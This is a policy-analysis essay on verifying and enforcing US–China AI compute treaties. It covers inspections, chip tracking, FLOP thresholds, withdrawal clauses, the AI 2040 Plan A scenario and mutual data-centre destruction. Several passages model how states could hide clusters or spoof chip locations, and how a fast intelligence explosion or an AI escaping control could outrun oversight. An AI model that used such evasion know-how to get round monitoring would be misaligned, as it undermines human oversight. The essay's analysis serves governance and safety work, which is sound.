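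Scher and colleagues similarly rate power use as very useful for international checks on sites of 10,000 chips or more, but give it no role at 1,000 or below. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about the larger sites, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a steady 10 megawatts. An inspector can tell these apart from data centres by visiting, and the MIRI team suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter.

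Supply records can reveal much smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through the supply chain rather than relying on spotting secret data centres, partly because many small sites may soon be able to train one model together. This should work well for new chips, which come from a few factories, but less well for chips already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for. A secret programme would need less than 2% of those for the ten-week run. Smuggling makes the records less reliable, and Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China.

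Inspections can confirm a suspicion about almost any site, but inspectors first need to know where to look. A whistleblower could tell them, whatever the size of the building. The draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Secret work by a small military team would be the hardest to expose this way.

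Using several methods together makes a hidden site easier to find. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a site, all three would miss it only one time in eight. In practice their failures would be linked, since a government that has hidden a site from satellites has probably thought about the sales records too.

Local officials could also hide a cluster without their national government's approval. In the 2010s, officials in the Chinese provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Provincial officials might shelter an AI company in the same way, and Washington would struggle to tell whether Beijing had approved the breach.

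### What a state could do with the warning

Under the draft, B would first raise its concern with A, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If B was still not satisfied, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council agreed, A would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

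The draft fixes no times for stronger responses. Those in the table are rough estimates and would vary with how well B had prepared.

| Response | Time before it takes effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Up to 5 days | An honest answer |
| Challenge inspection | 1 to 2 weeks | The suspected state's agreement |
| Sanctions | Several months to more than a year | Allies, and how much the target needs imports |
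| Resumed development | A few weeks to 3 months or more | Chips and research teams kept ready |
| Sabotage | Days if access already exists, otherwise many months | Hackers or insiders in place |
| Military force | Days to 2 weeks | A known target and a willingness to risk war |

With a week's warning, B has time to ask for an explanation and get a reply. If the reply is unconvincing, only sabotage or force could stop the run in time. With three months, B can inspect one site and then another. It can also restart its own training as a precaution and stop again if the inspectors find nothing. A year gives B time to gather allies, apply sanctions and rebuild a research programme it had closed. Sanctions may still fail, as they did with North Korea's nuclear programme. Extending the warning from one week to three months probably matters most for peace, because it gives B alternatives to an attack.

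The draft's voting rules could waste that time. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so China or the United States could block a visit to a site on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the MIRI team modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but under the draft, the accused power would also have to agree to any formal finding against it.

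Either power could decide on its own to attack a suspected data centre, but it would need the other's permission to inspect one. If B had "credible evidence" of a serious violation, it could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but B could veto any finding against itself.

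Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments will use force whether or not a treaty allows it, and that clear conditions for using force strengthen deterrence and make misuse less likely. This is plausible when two great powers confront a small state, but between the great powers, the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. A right to inspect that no state can veto would do more to prevent war.

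### Secrets and targets

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers the state. If no arrangement does both, rivals keep arming even though each would save money by stopping. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

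The MIRI draft would require extensive disclosure. Registers would list the location of every covered cluster, the number and type of its chips, and how they are connected. Inspectors would see the code and data behind every medium-sized training run. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. A rival could use this information to copy better methods or choose targets.

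Scher and colleagues see some benefit in exposing targets, because governments can more easily disable chips gathered in known places, which helps to deter a breakout. But this exposure also gives a government that fears a preventive attack a reason not to sign. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed its failure to cooperate with UN weapons inspectors, as a precedent for protective actions. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors might remember that Iraq was bombed after admitting them.

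One reply is that rivals already know where the largest data centres are, so a register would add little, though it would reveal more about small or military sites. For sensitive sites, the draft would allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners, but Scher and colleagues admit that other states might find this unfair. Chips could also report their position by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this might reveal only a chip's general location. The method's weak point is that anyone who extracted the secret key stored in a chip could fake its location.

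Other techniques keep the chips' work confidential. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices vetted by both sides that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the owner's declaration. The analysis could run confidentially, so that inspectors learned of a mismatch without seeing the model or the code. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could also confirm that the chip was doing its declared work and reveal nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

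Inspectors could limit the connections between chips without access to any code. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside could therefore still serve users, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. At the MIRI team's rate, however, 128 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP on their own in about three months, so a cap this low would need smaller groups or additional checks.

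On-chip mechanisms that can resist a competent state may take two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors will need to enter the buildings that house the chips. The treaty would therefore require the most access at the start, when the two governments trust each other least.

Confidential methods also work only on chips that inspectors have found. To show that it has no other chips, a state has to open its factories and sales records, and let foreigners question its researchers and sometimes visit military sites. Coe and Vaynman's objection is strongest here, and better devices inside declared data centres do little to weaken it.

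### The draft and the four questions

A state's gain from moving first depends partly on how it can leave the treaty. The draft would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. This is meant to prevent a breakout disguised as a withdrawal. But a government that had lost faith in the treaty would have a reason to cheat secretly or expel the inspectors overnight, because it would lose the chips it wanted to use if it left lawfully.

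Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, in which each power could permanently shut off the other's clusters with a kill switch. Neither would gain by using its switch first as long as the other could respond by using its own. If one side secretly disabled the switches in its own clusters, or had enough hidden chips, it could shut off the other's clusters without losing its own AI programme.

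The research restrictions give B more warning because they slow the spread of better algorithms, which lengthens A's breakout. But they also slow B's response, because after a few years its best researchers will have moved to other work. B could keep a small team ready to resume, although A might suspect that team of preparing a breakout.

Each government would see the other's declared chips far better than it does in a race. The draft would also forbid interference with spy satellites and similar monitoring, and give each government a formal channel for raising what it finds. Undeclared chips would remain the main source of doubt.

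After a breach, the council could order closer monitoring, make the violator surrender chips or call for sanctions. These milder penalties could work against a smaller country, but imposing them on the United States or China would require the offender's own vote, which leaves the other power to act alone.

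## Single thresholds and graduated limits on compute

A bright-line threshold is a single number that separates permitted from forbidden activity. The MIRI draft sets one at 10^24 FLOP, so it would allow a model trained with 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP and ban one trained with 1.1 × 10^24, although nothing known about AI makes the first safe and the second dangerous. Under a graduated limit, duties or consequences rise in steps. Rivals probably find a single number easier to agree on, but in a crisis it may leave them with few sensible responses to a small breach.

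### Why a round number helps

People who need to coordinate often settle on a focal point, the option that each expects the others to expect. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes informal experiments in which people had to match one another's answers without talking. When he told them to meet a stranger in New York but gave no place or time, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. In another test, 41 people each named a sum of money, which they would receive if everyone named the same sum. Twelve wrote $1,000,000, and only three wrote a number that was not a power of ten.

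People who propose compute limits also choose round numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and found starting thresholds for regulation of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. All four are powers of ten, but Schelling found that a focal point also has to be unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one. Governments would therefore have to negotiate which power of ten to use, but its roundness would then help keep the limit in place.

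A focal point can work even when the two sides want different things. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders must each order troops to a line on a map without consulting the other. The armies will clash if the lines overlap or leave a wide gap. Each commander wants more land, but in puzzles like this the side disadvantaged by the obvious line often accepts it because it knows the other side expects it to. Similarly, a government that would prefer a cap of 3 × 10^24 might accept 10^24 because, if it argues for its preferred number, its rival can argue for 5 × 10^24.

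Numerical limits also prevent some disputes about wording. Under a ban on "dangerous AI", diplomats would have to argue over every model, whereas inspectors can calculate a FLOP count. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

The firmest limits in war separate different kinds of action rather than different amounts of the same action. Schelling pointed out that a rule of "no gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A compute cap is like "some gas" because it limits an amount. A cap of 10^24 stands out from one of 1.2 × 10^24 only because the number is round and the parties signed a treaty that specifies it.

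### How the number becomes a tripwire

An army can retreat to a river without its enemy expecting it to retreat again, because the river is the obvious place to make a stand. If it gives up the river, no line behind it is as obvious a place to stop. A government that catches its rival breaking a compute cap at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP has a similar problem. Ending the treaty would give up a great deal over a breach that may be harmless. But if the government does nothing, it can't easily explain why it would object to 1.5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24, and the rule loses its authority.

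One clause of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues makes this worse because it would have governments assume that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence. That assumption could trigger the draft's provisions for sabotage and military strikes. A much milder clause would require a government that discovers an excessive run to report it, halt it and wait for permission to resume. The draft does not specify how large or suspicious a breach must be for the first clause to apply instead of the second.

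Because nobody can predict the exact yield of a nuclear test, Washington and Moscow recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year would not count as violations. A test of 160 kilotons was therefore not automatically a crisis. The two sides still argued over compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, relying on seismic estimates that many American seismologists thought were too high.

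### Compute lines already in law

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* shows that the figure was unchanged as of 27 July 2026. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it is supposed to amend the number when better algorithms or hardware require it.

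A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Act also has a lower threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission proposed 10^22 FLOP in a working paper, then chose 10^23 in its final guidelines. The Commission could make this tenfold change because it didn't need any rival power to agree.

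In the United States, President Biden's executive order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York later used the same figure in laws that make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Schelling would expect this reuse, because precedent is one of the things that make a choice obvious.

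These thresholds trigger legal duties, but none of them forbids a training run. A company that exceeds the European threshold by 20% has more paperwork, and no foreign government feels threatened. The laws show that officials can define and use a FLOP threshold, but they offer little evidence about what would happen if a great power crossed one that it had promised its rival not to cross.

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

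American export controls are a closer comparison, because they forbid something and target a rival. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling China any chip that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, so Nvidia reduced its connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing power unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. Nvidia made the H800 from the newer H100 in a similar way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

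In October 2023 Washington dropped the connection test and added one for processing power per unit of chip area, which brought both chips under control. The new rule had steps. Exporters needed a licence for the most powerful chips and had to notify the government before exporting some weaker ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the lower step's threshold of 2,400. That is about 15% of an H100's score, but the H20's large, fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would control any chip redesigned around the threshold "the very next day". Washington did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and three months later it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

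Nvidia stayed just within the rules, as many navies did after 1922 when they built cruisers right up to the new treaty limit. Developers under a compute cap would probably also plan their runs to finish just below it. The closer they came, the more often a counting error or a restarted run would push one of them over the cap.

The United States could close the first loophole in a year because it did not need China's consent, but under a treaty it would need the consent of the state using the loophole.

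### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

Even if everyone obeys a fixed compute limit, it permits more capable models as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, governments would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP after one year to about 3.3 × 10^23 at the slow end of that range, or 1.7 × 10^22 at the fast end. The range is so wide that two honest governments could disagree about whether last year's limit is still safe.

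Training compute is also a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was less capable in most respects. OpenAI had apparently started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of data. A cap set between the two models' training compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable GPT-5.

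Developers can also spend more compute on inference, for instance by letting a model reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that with enough inference compute, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. It finds that all existing threshold regimes attach their duties to training compute and none to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, the adaptation of an existing model, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Developers can also save training compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

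*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a critique by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve closer scrutiny. Scholefield and colleagues accept thresholds as an "initial filter" and cite a proposal by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise them as often as every couple of months. Rule-makers can also close some of the gaps. Under the European guidelines, for example, a model distilled from a larger general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose.

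This is a good defence of thresholds that trigger tests, because a regulator can still examine a suspicious model that falls below the threshold. It is a weaker defence of a ban between rivals, under which any country that exceeds the threshold has broken the agreement. Rivals would also find it hard to renegotiate the threshold every couple of months.

### Limits that rise in steps

The MIRI draft is partly graduated, because medium-sized training runs below the ban threshold need inspectors' approval. Officials could pause such a run if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also test finished models to find out how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. The tests would give them evidence for lowering the threshold before it became dangerously high.

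Scher and colleagues also sketch how governments might reach the full treaty in stages, though they call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly lists of their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the ban and test ways to verify it, and the treaty would come into force in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

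Staging lets inspectors practise before much depends on them, and a missed notification in the second stage would be embarrassing but wouldn't breach a ban. However, the sketch has no dates or conditions for moving to the next stage, so two governments could stay in the second stage for years and keep racing, though with better information about each other.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which crossing a compute threshold brings scrutiny instead of a ban. The national AI safety institutes would set the threshold. Developers above it would have to let these institutes or other public bodies test their models at intervals during training, and pass audits of their security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the project. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and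 it would not exempt an international laboratory.

A slight overshoot matters much less under this design, because the developer has only missed an inspection. The sharp threshold is now the institutes' verdict, which is harder to agree on than a FLOP count. Scholefield and colleagues call the testing of AI models an immature science and note that small changes to a test's wording can alter the result significantly. They also cite researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If an American institute demanded a pause and a Chinese institute saw no need for one, neither could cite an obvious number to support its position.

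Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests raising a compute cap gradually as governments meet "relaxation conditions", which would have to cover AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. He wants these conditions to track the real level of risk, but the ones that are easiest to verify tend to track it least accurately. A fixed expiry date, for example, is unambiguous but unrelated to risk. A period without AI accidents is fairly easy to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident.

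Tests of a model's safeguards can mislead too. In one example from Finke, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

Since nobody can yet write good conditions, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to draft them. If governments could not agree on its proposals by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse. He admits that a known end date gives developers a reason to spend the last part of the term preparing to race.

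### How much notice a departing state should give

Proposals for AI treaties differ on how much notice a state must give before withdrawing. Finke recommends four months, Miotti six, and the MIRI team twelve.

Finke bases his figure on how long a data centre takes to build. He imagines a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice of withdrawal when construction started would be free to act when it ended. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had shorter notice periods. If there were no such outsider, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. Governments could also raise the limit for everyone when an outsider catches up, much as an escalator clause in a later naval treaty let members build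 more ships.

A notice period also protects the states that stay in the agreement. In the earlier example of two states under a cap, B needed two months to decide what to do and three more to restart training. With four months' notice, B would be ready one month after A was free to train, and with six, one month before. Even four months would usually be enough, because A would still need most of a year to gain a decisive lead. But a state that planned to leave could prepare in secret before giving notice, and a state in a hurry might not give notice at all.

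### A 20% breach during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose the MIRI limit is in force and Chinese warships have begun stopping merchant ships bound for Taiwan. American inspectors report that a Chinese company's training run, approved for just under 10^24 FLOP, has reached 1.2 × 10^24. On 1,600 H100s, the extra computation would have taken about a day and a half.

China would gain almost nothing from the breach itself. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 20% more compute adds about as much ability as two months of that progress. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, was trained with 2.5 times as much compute as this run. The United States would also have plenty of warning if this were the only breach.

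It would be much harder to tell why the breach had happened. The company might have cheated, with or without Beijing's approval, or miscounted. Scher and colleagues count operations in the developer's number format or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. A company that counted its 8-bit operations as half as many 16-bit ones would report half the required figure, an error far greater than 20%. But if Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan that week, American officials might assume that the run was part of a plan.

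Single thresholds and graduated limits differ in what happens after a run exceeds the limit. Suppose first that the treaty's only rule is that any run above the limit frees the other side from its obligations. If China exceeds the limit and Washington invokes the rule, inspections end just when each government most wants to know what the other is doing. If Washington doesn't invoke it, critics will call the treaty worthless. Beijing will probably read either choice as a signal about Taiwan.

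Now suppose that the two governments had agreed on steps like these beforehand.

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% over the limit at a declared site | Halt the run, seal the model and explain within five days |
| More than 25% over, or a second breach within two years | Also switch off a tenth of the violator's AI chips for three months |
| A run at a hidden site, or a refusal to halt | The other side may resume its own training at once |

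Washington can ask for the first step without threatening anyone, and Beijing can agree the same day because it would lose only about a week's work on a modest cluster. Agreement would not prove that China has no hidden sites. Refusing such a small concession would be far more alarming than the breach, and would give Washington a better reason to move to the last step. Even then, the agreed response is to resume training, which is much less dangerous than attacking a data centre.

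The steps would not help if the crisis itself cut off inspectors' access. China might expel all foreign inspectors to protect its military secrets, and Washington would then have to decide whether that counted as a refusal. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty is even more vulnerable, because outside testers need access to the model as well as the building. Finke's withdrawal clause would at least give Washington four months to change its mind after announcing that it was leaving, although Beijing might treat the announcement as the start of a race.

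### How steps can wear a limit away

If the first penalty in a graduated scheme is mild, a government risks little by exceeding the limit slightly. It could go over by 20%, apologise, and do the same a few months later. If each breach became the new limit, thirteen of them would raise the limit more than tenfold, and no single increase would look worth a confrontation. A single threshold with a harsh penalty is less vulnerable to this, as long as the other side is willing to impose it.

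Governments can also loosen a limit by failing to revise it, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, two years without a revision loosen the cap about as much as twelve successive increases of 20%. Scher and colleagues present their treaty's consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but the same rule would let either power block a reduction. A treaty could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless both powers agreed to keep it, so that neither could block a reduction alone.

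Repeated breaches need a different safeguard. The excess could be deducted from the violator's next run, so that a company that reached 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP could use only 0.8 × 10^24 on the next one. Breaches could also be counted together, as in the second row of the table, so that a government could not keep breaching the limit and face only the lowest penalty each time. The last step should probably depend on conduct, such as hiding a site or refusing to halt, rather than on another number, because two rivals are less likely to disagree about whether a run stopped than about whether it was 20% or 30% over the limit.

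## AI 2040: Plan A, a managed slowdown with growing compute

Governments that limit compute have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes nearly the opposite in its main plan, Plan A, under which governments slow algorithmic progress and let the world's stock of chips keep growing under inspection. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, and five co-authors present the plan as a story because they think most AI policies look workable only until someone writes down, step by step, how they would succeed. They recommend the plan but do not expect governments to adopt it.

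### The deal of 2029

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks it would otherwise arrive in 2030, and the deal delays it until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement meant to work between governments that do not trust each other. Each knows where the other's existing chips are, both control the new ones, and they audit each other's data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in data centres large enough to declare. Governments could easily track that share, but the remaining 1% would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, based on the scenario's world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

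Under Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 25% to 100% a year until 2040. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this amounts to a hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Governments still limit how fast anyone can add chips or robots by auctioning permits, according to Buteau in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*.

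The rules for algorithms are stricter. Companies can study new methods but have to publish them, and an international Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. From 2035 to 2040, governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts. This is a slowdown only compared with the race, since world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the AI Futures Project's economic model.

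Plan A relies on chips rather than better algorithms for two main reasons. First, with plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, which are easier to check than smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Second, a better algorithm, unlike a data centre, can leak to a secret laboratory overnight.

### A hidden project with half a million chips

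One of the scenario's authors assumes that a government might hide about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world would have 200 million H100-equivalents at the time, about half of them used for AI research.

500,000 ÷ 200 million = 0.25% of all compute

500,000 ÷ 100 million = 0.5% of the compute used for AI research

The declared laboratories would therefore have 200 times as much research compute as the hidden one. A week of their work would take the hidden laboratory almost four years. Dozens of companies would share the declared chips, so the hidden laboratory's gap with any single company would be smaller, but the companies would also publish everything and build on one another's results.

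Research speed probably doesn't rise in proportion to compute. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion (a runaway period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software) about five times faster. If the same rule held for a project with less compute, the hidden project would move about 40 times more slowly than the declared laboratories together. After the hundredfold growth to 2033, the laboratories would have 20,000 times as much compute as the hidden project, unless it found more chips.

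The same 500,000 chips look harmless in Plan A only because everyone else has far more compute. Under the MIRI draft, they would be a grave breach. At the chip speed the draft assumes, they would pass 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit, in a little over two days.

Leaked algorithms would narrow the gap only if the hidden project used them and the declared laboratories did not. Plan A makes this fairly likely, since companies must publish even the methods that the Consortium then bans. Another sevenfold advance like the transformer would reduce the effective gap from 200-fold to under 30-fold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a hidden project could cancel a 200-fold gap in just under five years, and a 20,000-fold gap in nine, by using advances that the declared laboratories were forbidden to use. For this reason, Plan A also tries to slow research on algorithms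 and to have capability come from hardware.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The conclusion needs another number. A government whose project stays hidden but turns out too slow has lost only some chips, so what matters is the comparison

chance of success × gain > chance of detection × penalty

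Suppose a secret project has an 8% chance of a success worth 100 and a 50% chance of being detected. If the penalty is 10, the expected gain of 8 exceeds the expected loss of 5, and the government cheats. Raising the penalty to 60 raises the expected loss to 30, which is enough to deter it. A commenter on the group's blog adds that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the deal would slow America whether or not the secret project succeeded. That makes the penalty even more important, because China would also lose this benefit if it were caught.

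One author is more confident about 2040, when they expect improved lie detectors and confidential verification to rule out hidden projects. Until someone made these tools work, governments would have to rely on the weaker methods in the MIRI draft.

### Data centres as hostages

Plan A punishes violations through what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. Each side's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending encrypted "continue" messages. A government that detects a violation stops sending the messages and destroys the violator's data centres, and it expects to lose its own in return.

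This leaves less to guesswork than MAIM, because the two governments build the vulnerability in deliberately.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres invite seizure, sabotage or a hasty attack during a false alarm. He compares them unfavourably with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. The comparison is a little unfair, because a surprise attack on the data centres would not destroy the victim's retaliatory missiles. But Friedman is right about what he calls "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure, because a government that expected to lose its data centres within days would have a reason to start the forbidden research at once. He also complains that the plan treats countries such as Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations, although they might not want to host another power's military targets.

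Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres, because the fear of retaliation that prevents an unprovoked attack also discourages a justified one. Suppose the United States cheats and China finds out. If China destroys the American data centres, it loses its own, and the Americans may already have copied their new models and algorithms elsewhere. If China races instead, it keeps its data centres.

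China would also have to destroy the cheating country's chip factories and robots, because a country with intact factories could soon rebuild its data centres, and one with billions of robots could soon rebuild the factories. By then, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips when far less money was at stake.

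The threat is less credible from China than from the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", where the other side can't attack them, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The United States holds 80% of these chips and China holds 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one. An American president could reasonably doubt that Beijing would choose that outcome, and might see less risk in cheating.

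A third AI power would complicate this further. If only Chinese forces could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

It is also unclear how the governments would agree that a violation had happened. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan details how governments would monitor and destroy compute but contains no decision procedures. If Chinese auditors called a training run a violation and American auditors called it a bug, the two governments would need a way to settle the question before anyone launched a missile.

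### What happens if the deal fails

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire waits outside the gates. If the deal collapsed, AI systems would have far more compute with which to improve themselves than they had when it began. Using the rule that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 shortens like this:

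| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The rule is a rough estimate and may not hold over a ten-thousandfold increase. Banned algorithms would have the opposite effect, because a cheater could immediately use years of published methods.

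If breakout takes 15 days, the other side barely has time for a challenge inspection of the kind in the MIRI draft. If it takes 14 hours, leaders would have to detect the violation, believe it and act on it within a day. Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove the risk of leaders hesitating, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone had checked it. Automatic strikes would also contradict the agreement that Bessent said Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions.

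Holding AI at expert level from 2035 makes the problem worse in one respect, because compute would keep growing at perhaps 60% a year and five years of waiting would leave about ten times as many chips for a breakout. Gan used a game-theory model to test whether a pause can last under such conditions.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If the race was almost certain to end in human extinction, a faster race could hardly be worse. Forethought contrasts this with a case where a shortage of compute would have prevented any intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. Plan A could then create the danger it was meant to prevent. The AI Futures Project's view is close to the first case, since it expects an unrestrained race to end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

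The United States would also restart the race with a smaller lead. China would have a much larger share of the world's compute than before and access to every published algorithm. This gives China a good reason to sign and the United States a reason to leave early. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up the most safety when the race is close. Forethought thinks the reduction in risk from uncontrolled AI outweighs the increased chance of Chinese dominance, but would prefer a version that kept the present balance.

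### An algorithm that needs few chips

A hidden project could also succeed if it found an algorithm that needed very little compute. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one commenter argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find such an algorithm. He would make it a crime to share advanced methods outside a group of vetted scientists, much as the US government restricted publications on radar and nuclear weapons.

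One participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than the leading models have been rare, and that nobody has shown why Plan A would put more effort into finding them. Another estimates that 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory could not use it. One of the scenario's authors adds that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

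The historical record is reassuring about the next year or two, but less so about eleven years in which thousands of researchers read everything the leading laboratories discover. If someone found such an algorithm, the declared data centres might be more dangerous than the hidden ones, because they would have thousands of times more chips to run it on.

Both governments could also use shared research to cheat. If both had a very efficient algorithm, either could run it on a few chips without the other noticing. A participant in the discussion raised this objection to the proposal for vetted scientists, under which Chinese officials would work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The objection applies at least as well to Plan A, where everyone can read the research. Only fear of losing control of the system would then restrain either government.

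Some defenders think that would be enough, because leaders frightened enough to sign the deal would be too frightened to break it. Others answer that fear only makes governments agree on a lower limit, and that each still gains an advantage by slightly exceeding it. The second argument is convincing for small violations but weaker for building superintelligence, because the government that built it would be among the first to suffer if it escaped control.

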